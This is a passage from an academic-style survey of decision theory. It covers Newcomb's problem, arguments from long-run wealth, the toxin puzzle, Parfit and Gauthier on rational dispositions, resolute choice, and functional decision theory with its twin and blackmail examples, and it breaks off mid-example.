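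Chloe notices that when she leans towards black, white starts to look better, and vice versa, until she is equally inclined to both. She therefore tries judging *strategies*, which can choose each door with some probability, by their average winnings in a long run where the money is behind each door half the time. Every strategy seems to average $50, so she concludes that choosing each door half the time is not irrational. Erica points out that the predictor can foresee individual picks, so a player who opens each door half the time still finds the money on only 20 per cent of her visits and averages $20. Chloe then proposes to calculate as if the predictor could not foresee individual picks, and Erica answers with a third game.

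A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time forecasts which envelope the player will take. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the forecast was Y, and otherwise nothing. The two envelopes look equally good to Chloe when she is 7/8 likely to take X, because X then contains the money 7/8 · 10% + 1/8 · 90% = 20 per cent of the time and is worth $20 on average. But if she plays this strategy against a predictor who foresees her picks, she averages only 1/8 · $20 + 7/8 · 10% · $100 = $11.25. Erica takes Y every time and makes $20. Chloe can say that she would have done as well as anyone if she had been unpredictable, but she knows that she is predictable.

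So Chloe gives up looking for one long run in which to compare everybody. She lets each player keep her own, and changes what she measures. A choice creates wealth to the extent that it brings more money than the alternative would have brought in the same long run, and it squanders wealth to the extent that it brings less:

wealth created by A = R(A | A) − R(alternative | A)

In the end, she proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would create more wealth or squander less. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing creates $101,000 − $100,000 = $1,000, and one-boxing squanders $901,000 − $900,000 = $1,000. In the door game, each choice squanders $60, so Chloe may choose either door.

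Chloe defends this measure with an analogy to inherited wealth. We judge how wisely an heir invests by what his investments add to his fortune, not by how rich he is. Erica replies that her choice increased her fortune by a million dollars. Chloe asks her to imagine that the predictor had paid the contents of the opaque box into their bank accounts the day before, leaving them to decide only whether to take the $1,000. Erica's choice would then add nothing to her fortune and Chloe's would add $1,000. Chloe argues that the timing of the payment should not matter, so the right baseline is what each would have had if she had chosen differently.

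In the envelope game, a player who takes X averages $10 but would have got $20 from Y, so she squanders $10. A player who takes Y gets $20 but would have averaged $90 from X, so she squanders $70. Chloe must therefore take X and make half as much as Erica. She accepts this because she thinks people can end up poor because they are rational. Her position is consistent, but someone who wants the money has little reason to adopt it. The $90 that Erica supposedly gave up was available only because she is the kind of player who takes Y.

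Erica also argues that it was worth giving up $1,000 to get a long run in which the million is usually there. Chloe answers that the predictor could have made every forecast before the first round, so nothing Erica does can bring about that long run. Erica grants that she did not cause it, but says she can take credit for it because her choices are evidence of it. This brings them back to whether evidence or causation should count, and neither persuades the other.

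### Games with equal opportunities

Wells thinks wealth comparisons can be fair as long as every player has the same chance of finding the money. He starts with a game without a predictor, in which a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. Players can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, those who take it for free gain $1,000 and those who pay lose $2,000. Both groups had the same chance of getting the cheque, so the poorer players in this game did choose badly.

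He then adds a predictor without changing those chances. After the coin lands, she forecasts whether the player will pay for the box. She also controls a light. She turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and she forecast that the player would take the box for free. She turns it off if the box holds the bill and she forecast that the player would pay. Otherwise, she tosses a coin to decide. Players see the light before choosing, unless they pay $2,000 not to.

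For simplicity, suppose that the predictor never errs. Consider a follower of EDT who sees the light on. If she pays for the box, the predictor foresaw it, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying therefore guarantees a gain of $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a 1/3 chance that it holds the bill, and her average gain is about $2,667, so she pays. If the light is off, she also pays, because taking the box for free guarantees a loss of $4,000, while paying loses about $3,667 on average. Overall, paying loses $2,000 on average, and she can foresee this. She would do better to pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then take the box for free. The free box gains $1,000 on average, so her average loss would be $1,000. A follower of CDT takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, and gains $1,000 on average.

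One defence of EDT is that its followers would do as well as followers of CDT if they could bind themselves in advance to take the box for free. Wells answers that followers of CDT cannot bind themselves either, so this inability does not explain why they do better. Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the players are not in the same position when they decide whether to pay the fee. One knows that she will use EDT afterwards and the other knows that she will use CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen next.

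Weatherson doubts that Ahmed can consistently give this reply. In Newcomb's problem, too, someone who knows that she follows EDT expects a full box, while someone who knows that she follows CDT expects an empty one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original objection to CDT is also unfair. Weatherson's point seems right, at least for players who know how they will choose.

Weatherson also offers his own game, which avoids the complaint. A fair coin lands where the player can see it but a demon cannot. The demon has already predicted the player's strategy. She announces "Up" or "Down", and he tries to guess how the coin landed. If her announcement surprises him or gives him no information, he guesses by tossing his own coin. The player receives these amounts.

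| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, everyone announces Up. If it lands tails, a follower of EDT expects the demon to have foreseen her announcement. Down would then bring her 44, because the demon will know that the coin landed tails, while Up would bring 34 on average, because he will have to guess. So she announces Down. But the demon can then also infer heads from Up, so she gets only 40 when the coin lands heads, and her average over the whole game is 42.

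A player who follows Gallow's version of CDT compares what each announcement adds. If the demon foresaw Up, announcing Up brings 34 and announcing Down would have brought 22. If he foresaw Down, the figures are 44 and 40. Up adds more in both cases, so she announces it on tails as well as heads. The demon learns nothing, all four results of announcing Up are equally likely, and she averages 127. When the two players first choose differently, both have seen tails and know what they would have announced on heads.

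This doesn't support CDT either. If the 400 in the table were 50, the player who always says Up would average 39.5, and the follower of EDT would again be richer. But neither player considers that number when the coin lands tails, which is the only case where they disagree. Weatherson concludes that arguments from riches are really about which theory a person would have done best to adopt at the start, a comparison that Preston Greene has proposed making openly. Weatherson also concludes that supporters of EDT can't coherently use these arguments to assess acts.

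The choice of which cases to average over can also matter when there is no predictor. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) describes an example in which captors privately toss a coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. In each of two rounds, a light indicates the result with 90 per cent reliability, green for freedom and red for torture. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. He forgets the first round before the second begins, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

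Paying cannot save John from torture, which half of all prisoners suffer whether they pay or not, and a prisoner who always pays loses about $1.09 on average. But paying produces extra red lights that carry no information. Over many prisoners, about 87 per cent of the red lights that payers see precede torture, against 90 per cent for those who never pay. A red light is therefore slightly less bad news for John if he pays, and EDT favours paying if he fears torture enough. Payers seem to do better when we average over sightings of a red light, even though they do worse when we average over prisoners. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the calculation depends on a disputed view of how to reason without knowing which round it is.

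### Paying for a box at an expected loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that followers of CDT can also lose money in a single choice. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer knows that she is right 75 per cent of the time. He has no coin or other randomising device that she cannot predict.

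Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25 per cent chance that it contains the $3. On average he receives 0.25 · $3 = $0.75 for his dollar and loses 25 cents. A follower of EDT sees this and buys nothing. A follower of CDT reasons that the contents are already fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first box or the second. The boxes are then worth

3(1 − p₁) and 3(1 − p₂)

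to him. Since p₁ and p₂ cannot add up to more than 1, the two values add up to at least $3, and at least one box is worth $1.50 or more. By the causal formula he gains at least 50 cents by buying that box, so he buys it. Over a thousand sales to such buyers, the seller takes in $1,000 and pays out about $750. Any price between $0.75 and $1.50 would give her a profit.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of choices at different times that together guarantee a loss. For example, after filling the boxes but before the sale, the seller could offer to cancel it for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He is then certain to lose 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

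The usual reply, that the rational chooser had worse opportunities, is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer would have been $1,000 poorer if she had taken only one box from the same pair, whereas the buyer would have been 25 cents richer on average if he had kept his dollar, even with the contents of the boxes unchanged.

A causalist might hope that the buyer will reconsider as he notices his own inclinations, as Chloe does with the doors. Leaning towards one box makes the other look better. But once he is equally inclined to both, each looks worth $1.50, and he still buys one. A causalist might then blame the loss on the rule against coins, since tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would let the buyer find the money half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But followers of EDT lose nothing under the same rule, and Wells rejected a similar excuse when followers of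 EDT could not bind themselves.

The causalist can still take Harper's view of the door game and say that no choice in such a case is rational. Or the causalist can accept the loss and appeal to Chloe's final measure. Gallow states it only for choices between two options and says that longer lists complicate it, but we can easily compare buying one particular box with buying nothing. Buying squanders 25 cents. Buying nothing squanders at least $1.25, because that box is full at least 75 per cent of the time when someone declines. By this measure the buyer chooses rationally but keeps losing money. I think most people would take that as a reason to doubt the measure.

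Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a bet of Ahmed's in which the loss is certain. The player is sure that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. The bet concerns the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together make it impossible for her to raise her arm now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | +$10 | −$1 |
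| Leave arm down | +$1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm brings more money in both columns, and she has no influence on P, so CDT favours raising it. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she leaves it down, P is true and she wins $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should leave it down. He thinks she should evaluate each act assuming it is compatible with the facts she cannot influence, and raising her arm is not compatible with P.

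The bet also raises a problem for the idea of squandered opportunities. By Chloe's measure, a player who leaves her arm down squanders $9, because she wins $1 when raising it would have won $10. But nobody could win that $10, because she would have to raise her arm when the past and the laws of nature rule this out. Ahmed makes a related point with Frankfurt cases, in which a person acts on his own but a hidden device would have made him do the same thing if he had been about to do otherwise. He argues that anyone who defends two-boxing by appeal to opportunities must say that certain opportunities exist in those cases too.

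### Which average counts as success

One-boxers and two-boxers can both claim that their choice succeeds in the long run, because they define success differently. Their definitions also give different results for the envelope game.

| Definition of long-run success | Newcomb's problem | Envelope game |
|---|---|---|
| Money each player holds after her own long run | One box | Y |
| Money each act would bring in the chooser's own long run | Both boxes | Neither choice passes |
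| Money an act adds, compared with its alternative | Both boxes | X |

Wells points out that the average return on an option, as one-boxers calculate it, is its expected value according to EDT. Claiming that the rational choice is the one with the highest average return therefore amounts to asserting EDT, which a two-boxer has no reason to accept. But Chloe's measures also assume a disputed theory, since they compare the acts with the contents of the boxes held fixed, as CDT does, and a one-boxer has no reason to accept that either.

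## Judging dispositions in place of acts (1983 to 1990)

One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which averages matter, but both use them to judge acts. In the 1980s several philosophers considered judging an agent's dispositions instead. A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as a tendency to keep promises. Someone can gain by having a disposition even if she loses when she acts on it, because other people may treat her differently once they know she has it. The philosophers disagreed about whether an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent.

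### A prize for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire with a vial of toxin that makes anyone who drinks it painfully ill for a day but does no lasting harm. He offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she knows is reliable will check her intention. If she passes, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks.

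| | Drinks in the afternoon | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | $1,000,000 and a day of illness | $1,000,000 |
| Did not intend to drink | A day of illness | Nothing |

By the afternoon she is in one row or the other, and in both she is better off not drinking. She would therefore like to intend to drink and then change her mind. But if she plans this at midnight, she does not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this. She could solve this by arranging that, if she doesn't drink, a hitman will kill her or her savings will go to a political party she hates. The billionaire's contract rules out such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

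Kavka explained her difficulty by saying that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. If they were commands that people give themselves, she could simply give herself one at midnight. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink. She therefore cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty, just as people cannot believe whatever they would like to believe.

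The puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem, since in both, whether the money is there is settled before the agent acts. But a follower of EDT would not drink either, because by the afternoon she has seen her bank balance, like a Newcomb player whose boxes are transparent. Kavka also stipulated that nobody has received the offer before, or that past winners drank less often than past losers, so she has no evidence from past cases that drinkers get rich.

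Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person could still collect the prize, because she can promise herself that she will drink, expect to keep the promise, and pass the scan. Drinking then brings her a day of pain and no benefit, but the disposition that leads her to drink has won her a million dollars, which far outweighs the pain.

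### Making oneself irrational

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined such cases as a possible objection to the self-interest theory. On this theory, each person has most reason to do what is best for himself, and it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for himself. Parfit called a person who never does what he believes will be worse for himself "never self-denying".

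Suppose a man who always does what he believes will be best for himself is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. The only other driver is a stranger. He offers her a large reward to take him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He is transparent, meaning he can't lie convincingly. He knows that once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he won't pay. The stranger can tell, and she leaves him in the desert for the night. He can't solve this by deciding to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. He would have been better off if he had been trustworthy.

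Parfit did not think this refuted the self-interest theory. The man suffers because of his disposition, and the theory also applies to acts that change dispositions. If he could have made himself trustworthy before the trip, the theory implies that it was irrational not to. Parfit compared him to a patient who ignores his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and dies, a death that nobody could blame on the advice.

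This defence has the odd consequence that it can be rational for someone to make himself disposed to act irrationally. Parfit adapted an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling to show that this is no contradiction. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe, threatening to shoot his children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, reels about the room, and tells the robber that because he loves his children, he would like them to be killed. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

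It is clearly rational for the man to take the drug, and it would be irrational for him to take an antidote while the robber is still there. But what he does under the drug's influence is irrational. Parfit therefore rejected the principle that an act cannot be irrational if its motive was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose. He called such cases "rational irrationality".

Parfit describes Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She works so hard that she sometimes collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. If she worked less, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier. But she would work less only if she cared less about the books, and then her work would bore her. If happiness is what is good for her, the self-interest theory implies that it is irrational for her to work her longest hours, and also irrational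 for her to get rid of the desire that makes her work them.

Parfit answered the objection that a theory cannot require the impossible, and that Kate cannot both keep the best motives and always act rationally. He replied that she could, in the relevant sense, have worked less, since only her own desires stopped her. He added that the man with the drug faces the same predicament on any plausible theory, because he either irrationally fails to take it or takes it and then acts irrationally.

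Suppose that the stranded driver could have become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep promises at a loss. According to the self-interest theory, he should then have acquired this belief, perhaps from a hypnotist who also made him forget why he wanted it. If everyone were in his position, the theory would be what Parfit called self-effacing, because everyone who followed it successfully would stop believing it. This goes further than the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, because the driver has to give up the criterion itself, while the index-fund investor can go on believing that returns are what matter. Parfit thought it natural to hope that the best theory of rationality is not self-effacing, but he saw no reason to assume this, since a theory may be true even if everyone would be better off not believing it.

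### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that an act could be rational because the disposition behind it was rational, an idea that later success-based decision theories took up. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) wanted to answer the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why he should keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it. Gauthier distinguished a straightforward maximiser, who is always disposed to do what is best for himself, from a constrained maximiser, who is disposed to hold back for the sake of a fair arrangement that benefits everyone, provided he expects others to do the same. As Parfit (2001) summarises the resulting view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for the agent, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition.

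Gauthier's main example has the same structure as the case of the two suspects. Two people meet, and each can cooperate or defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 2/3, and if both defect, each gets 1/3. Defecting dominates, so straightforward maximisers always defect, but constrained maximisers cooperate with people they believe are also constrained.

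If everyone could read everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would get 2/3 from each other and straightforward maximisers would never get more than 1/3. Gauthier made the weaker assumption that people are translucent, so that others can often tell how they are disposed, but not always. His argument then depends on how often people make mistakes. Let r be the share of the population that is constrained. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for a cooperator and gets exploited. In all other meetings both defect. A constrained maximiser then averages

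r · [p · 2/3 + (1 − p) · 1/3] + (1 − r) · (1 − q) · 1/3 = 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

and a straightforward maximiser averages

r · [q · 1 + (1 − q) · 1/3] + (1 − r) · 1/3 = 1/3 + 2rq/3

Both start from the 1/3 that people get when they defect on each other. Constrained maximisers gain 1/3 whenever they recognise each other and lose 1/3 whenever someone exploits them, while an exploiter gains 2/3 each time. Constrained maximisers do better on average if rp > (1 + r)q, which means

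p/q > 1 + 1/r

When half the population is constrained (r = 1/2), constrained maximisers do better only if the chance of mutual recognition, p, is more than three times the chance of exploitation, q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average about 0.43 and straightforward maximisers 0.40. If q rises to 0.3, the ratio falls below three and straightforward maximisers do better, with 0.43 against about 0.42. The ratio must exceed eleven if only a tenth of the population is constrained, and two even if nearly everyone is. According to the philosopher Mintoff, for constrained maximisers to do better, others must be sufficiently cooperative and know enough about how each person is disposed.

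The averages here cover all the meetings that a person with a given disposition can expect. Unlike the averages for mushroom pickers, they depend on how the person's disposition affects what other people do. But if an act is rational because the disposition behind it does well on average, its rationality can depend on people who have nothing to do with it. Suppose that mutual recognition is five times as likely as exploitation, and that two constrained maximisers have recognised each other and are about to cooperate. Their disposition is advantageous, and their cooperation therefore rational, if half the population is constrained but not if only a tenth is. Yet in both cases the two people have the same options and know that they can trust each other.

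It is also unclear what kind of thing the disposition is. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) offers two interpretations. On the first, it is a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. This would explain her behaviour without making it rational or fully voluntary. On the second, she has acquired a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. Exploiting them yields 1 and cooperating yields 2/3, so she no longer wants to exploit them if satisfying the new preference is worth more than 1/3 to her. Her cooperation is then rational by the ordinary standard, but nothing constrains her. MacIntosh prefers this interpretation, although Gauthier denied that his view was "straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

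MacIntosh also asks why a rational person would keep the disposition once she has gained its benefits. Suppose the other player moves first and has already cooperated. The reasoning that justified acquiring the disposition now justifies dropping it and defecting. If the agent cannot drop it, that explains why she cooperates, but it doesn't show that cooperating is rational.

### Resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen held that a rational person can adopt the plan that looks best at the outset and later carry it out because she adopted it, even if by then she would otherwise prefer something else. He called this resolute choice. In *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene groups it with Gauthier's constrained maximisation, because McClennen and Gauthier both accept that rational agents maximise but deny that such agents should always choose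 what is best at the moment of decision.

Suppose the ride home is worth $1,000 to the stranded driver and the reward is $100. McClennen's "sophisticated" chooser predicts her own later choices and considers only plans she would carry out. She knows she would not pay once she was home, so she cannot plan to, and the stranger leaves her behind. If she could buy a device for $50 that forced her to pay, she would buy it and end up $850 ahead. A resolute chooser plans to accept the ride and pay. The stranger can see that she means it, and she ends up $900 ahead without buying anything. McClennen argued that his account makes rationality "a positive capacity, not a liability" (quoted in Greene).

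The resolute driver is free to keep the $100, but she pays because she treats her plan as a reason to. It is hard to explain why the plan is a reason. If merely adopting a plan gave people reasons, they could give themselves a reason to do something pointless just by planning it. McClennen can reply that only a plan worth adopting gives people reasons. But drinking the toxin is part of such a plan, and in the afternoon nothing the woman wants depends on whether she drinks.

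People sometimes do well to let an earlier plan override a later preference. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to overpower his judgement. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn suggests that agents should classify the positions from which they may later choose as superior, inferior or incomparable to their present one, and guard against the inferior ones. Someone who has forgotten the facts or been brainwashed is in an inferior position, and someone who has learned more is in a superior one. The woman with the toxin knows more in the afternoon than she did at midnight, and her desires have not changed, so the reason for distrusting Ulysses's later choices doesn't apply to hers. A defender of resolute choice can still say that people who reconsider in the afternoon don't get the million. But that shows only that being resolute is advantageous, which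 Kavka and Parfit could both accept.

### The threat and the coconut

Trustworthiness is an attractive disposition, and most people already think it rational to keep promises, so Parfit used threats to test the inference from a good disposition to a rational act. Two transparent, never self-denying people share a desert island. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him too. He makes the other man his slave by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave can't safely kill him, because the bomb explodes unless the master regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can make himself a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. His master would then see that further threats are useless. It is rational for the slave to make this change, because it is very likely to free him.

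Becoming a threat-ignorer works, but one day the former master forgets that the other man has changed. He sees him pick a coconut and threatens to blow them both up unless he hands it over. The threat-ignorer knows the threat is real but refuses, and they both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse. If a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act, the benefits of being trustworthy cannot by themselves show that it is rational to keep a promise that is against one's interest.

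In 1986 Gauthier accepted that refusing was rational, and wrote of the example, "We are unmoved." Parfit recounts that Gauthier later revised his view, holding that it is rational to act on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. The threat-ignorer loses this reason when he hears the fatal threat, so he may hand over the coconut.

Parfit then altered the case. Suppose the man would have died years earlier if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better on the whole, even if it is about to kill him, so the revised view again implies that it is rational to refuse. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. It is very hard to believe that he should choose to die because his disposition once saved his life.

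Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. That would save the man on the island, but it would also undermine the argument for keeping promises. Once the stranded driver is home, he no longer needs the stranger's trust. If he could break his promise in secret and without harming his reputation, he would be better off losing his trustworthiness for long enough to do so. The versions of Gauthier's view on which the driver should pay also imply that the threat-ignorer should refuse in at least one form of the island case.

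Gauthier also held that the man who takes the drug acts rationally while under its influence, because his crazy behaviour convinces the robber that threats are useless. Parfit removed this benefit by supposing that the robber saw him take the drug and already knows what it does. The man now burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them achieves nothing, but the disposition behind it is still the best for him to have, so on Gauthier's view the act is rational. This seems a clear counterexample, since the man does not even intend the act to serve his aims.

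Gauthier first argued that people should start from the self-interest theory, see that they would do better by believing his own theory, and conclude that his theory is correct. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with an objection to this argument. The two theories are incompatible, so Gauthier's is false if the self-interest theory is true, and if the self-interest theory is false, it does not matter which beliefs it recommends. Gauthier later dropped this argument and argued directly from the benefits of accepting his view. But he granted that a demon could reward people for holding false beliefs about rationality. Parfit imagined a demon who rewards the belief that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. People would have good reason to acquire this belief, but it would still be false.

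A better argument came from Gauthier's exchange with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Both thought it could be rational to form an intention to retaliate, since the intention might prevent an attack. Lewis denied that it would be rational to retaliate if the attack came anyway. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy requires only the intention or the disposition. He regarded the acts as unwelcome side effects, because if the policy was good for the agent and its success depended on the acts, they could not be bad for him.

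A supporter of Gauthier could say that transparent agents cannot separate being disposed to pay from paying. The stranger gives rides only to people who will pay, so anyone who wants to be such a person must also accept having to pay. But the driver can be glad to have become someone who pays and still think, when he gets home, that paying is irrational, just as someone can accept a medicine with its side effects and still think the side effects are bad.

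Before the driver sets out, both philosophers would therefore advise him to become trustworthy if he can. They would disagree only about whether it is rational to pay at the end of the journey. Parfit left open that paying might be rational on other grounds, but the fact that the driver's trustworthiness got him home would not make it rational.

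## Success as the test of a decision theory (2007 to 2019)

Parfit concluded that an advantageous disposition can lead to irrational acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who works outside academic philosophy, took nearly the opposite view in blog posts in the late 2000s, claiming that rational agents should win. In his view, people who take both of Newcomb's boxes begin with an idea of what is reasonable and then have to explain why reasonable people leave with so little. He wanted to infer what is reasonable from the agents who leave with the most money.

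Nobody wins just by resolving to win, so the slogan needs a theory of how an agent should compare its options. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed one in *Functional Decision Theory*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

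### One choice for every copy

Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins reason in exactly the same way, and both know it.

Defecting dominates, as confessing did for the two suspects, so twins who follow CDT both defect and leave with $1,000 each. A follower of FDT asks what conclusion the reasoning she shares with her twin should reach. She gets $1,000,000 if they both cooperate and $1,000 if they both defect, so she cooperates. She does so even though she doesn't care what her twin wins or believe that any signal passes between the rooms.

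EDT also favours cooperating, because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate too. EDT and FDT differ over which correlations an agent should take into account. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither answer causes the other, but if that sum had a different value, both working calculators would show it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not connected in this way, because the second would still be pink if the first were green. An agent who follows FDT takes account of subjunctive dependence and ignores correlations like the shared colour. Newcomb's predictor resembles a second calculator, because she works out in advance what the agent's procedure will output.

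The calculation starts from a model of the world, drawn as a graph with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend on it. To evaluate an act under CDT, the agent finds the node that represents her physical act, cuts the arrows leading into it, sets it to that act, and recalculates everything downstream. Under FDT she does this to a different node, which represents the output of her decision procedure for the observation x that she has made. Arrows run from this node to her own act, to the acts of her copies, and to any forecast of what she will do. If V is the utility of the result and "do" stands for setting a node in this way, the rules are

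CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(my act = a), x]

FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(output of my procedure for x = a)]

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes because setting the act does not change what is in the opaque box. FDT instead sets the output of the agent's decision procedure, which also changes the prediction in the agent's model. It therefore gives the same expected utilities as EDT and recommends taking only the opaque box.

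Under FDT, an agent's observation determines which node she sets, but she doesn't hold its content fixed when she imagines choosing differently. So she leaves the $1,000 behind even when both boxes are transparent and she can see the million. For the same reason, Parfit's stranded driver would pay the stranger once he was home if he followed FDT. Gauthier and McClennen wanted similar results, but McClennen's resolute chooser must have made a plan beforehand, whereas a follower of FDT acts as she would have committed herself to act, even if she never had the chance to do so.

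Levinstein and Soares (2020) brought FDT into a philosophy journal with *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They explain that FDT generalises Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory of 2009 and succeeds Yudkowsky's "timeless" theory of 2010. The title comes from a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death perfectly predicts where the man will be, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. A follower of FDT stays and saves the money. A follower of CDT thinks he should do the opposite of whatever he expects to do, much like Chloe with the two doors.

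Suppose someone then offers the man, for $1, a coin that even Death cannot predict. It would give him an even chance of a life he values at $1,000,000. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account of CDT, he refuses because he treats Death's location as independent of his own and so believes he already has at least an even chance of survival. A causalist can reply that the man must break a tie between two cities somehow, and that CDT favours breaking it with the coin. If that reply fails, this is a more serious problem for CDT than Newcomb's, because the man turns down an even chance of survival to save $1.

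FDT requires an agent to imagine its decision procedure giving different outputs. If the procedure in fact outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, so an agent who imagines the other output is imagining a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how to work out in general what would follow, but they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, thinks this comparison could make things worse. He notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that in a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever they can derive from the false assumption, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT favoured two boxes, the opaque box would be both empty and full. Until someone finds another way for FDT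 to handle such cases, its verdicts depend on an intuitive sense of what counts as a copy or a forecast, which is easy to apply to identical twins but hard to apply to two people who think somewhat alike.

### Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, by paying her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so she blackmails them. A follower of FDT would refuse, so the blackmailer doesn't run the program.

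If the blackmailer has a chance e of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, refusers lose e · $1,000,000 on average and payers lose $1,000, so FDT favours refusing as long as e is below 0.1 per cent. At 0.09 per cent, refusers lose $900 on average, but nine in every ten thousand of them receive the demand, refuse it, and lose a million dollars that they could have kept by paying $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these people should refuse too.

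A follower of CDT who sees such a blackmailer coming would gladly bind himself to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a machine that followed CDT and could rewrite its own program would repair only part of the fault on its own. In their example, the machine will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, it rewrites itself to cooperate, because the change will carry over to the copy. If it misses that chance, it won't make the change afterwards, because the change would no longer affect the copy.

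Their case of retro blackmail uses this. A researcher obtains a machine's original program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the machine $150 million each unless the machine pays him $100 million. He is cautious and will release it only if he is convinced from the program that the machine will pay. After he obtains the program but before he decides, the machine has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can never pay.

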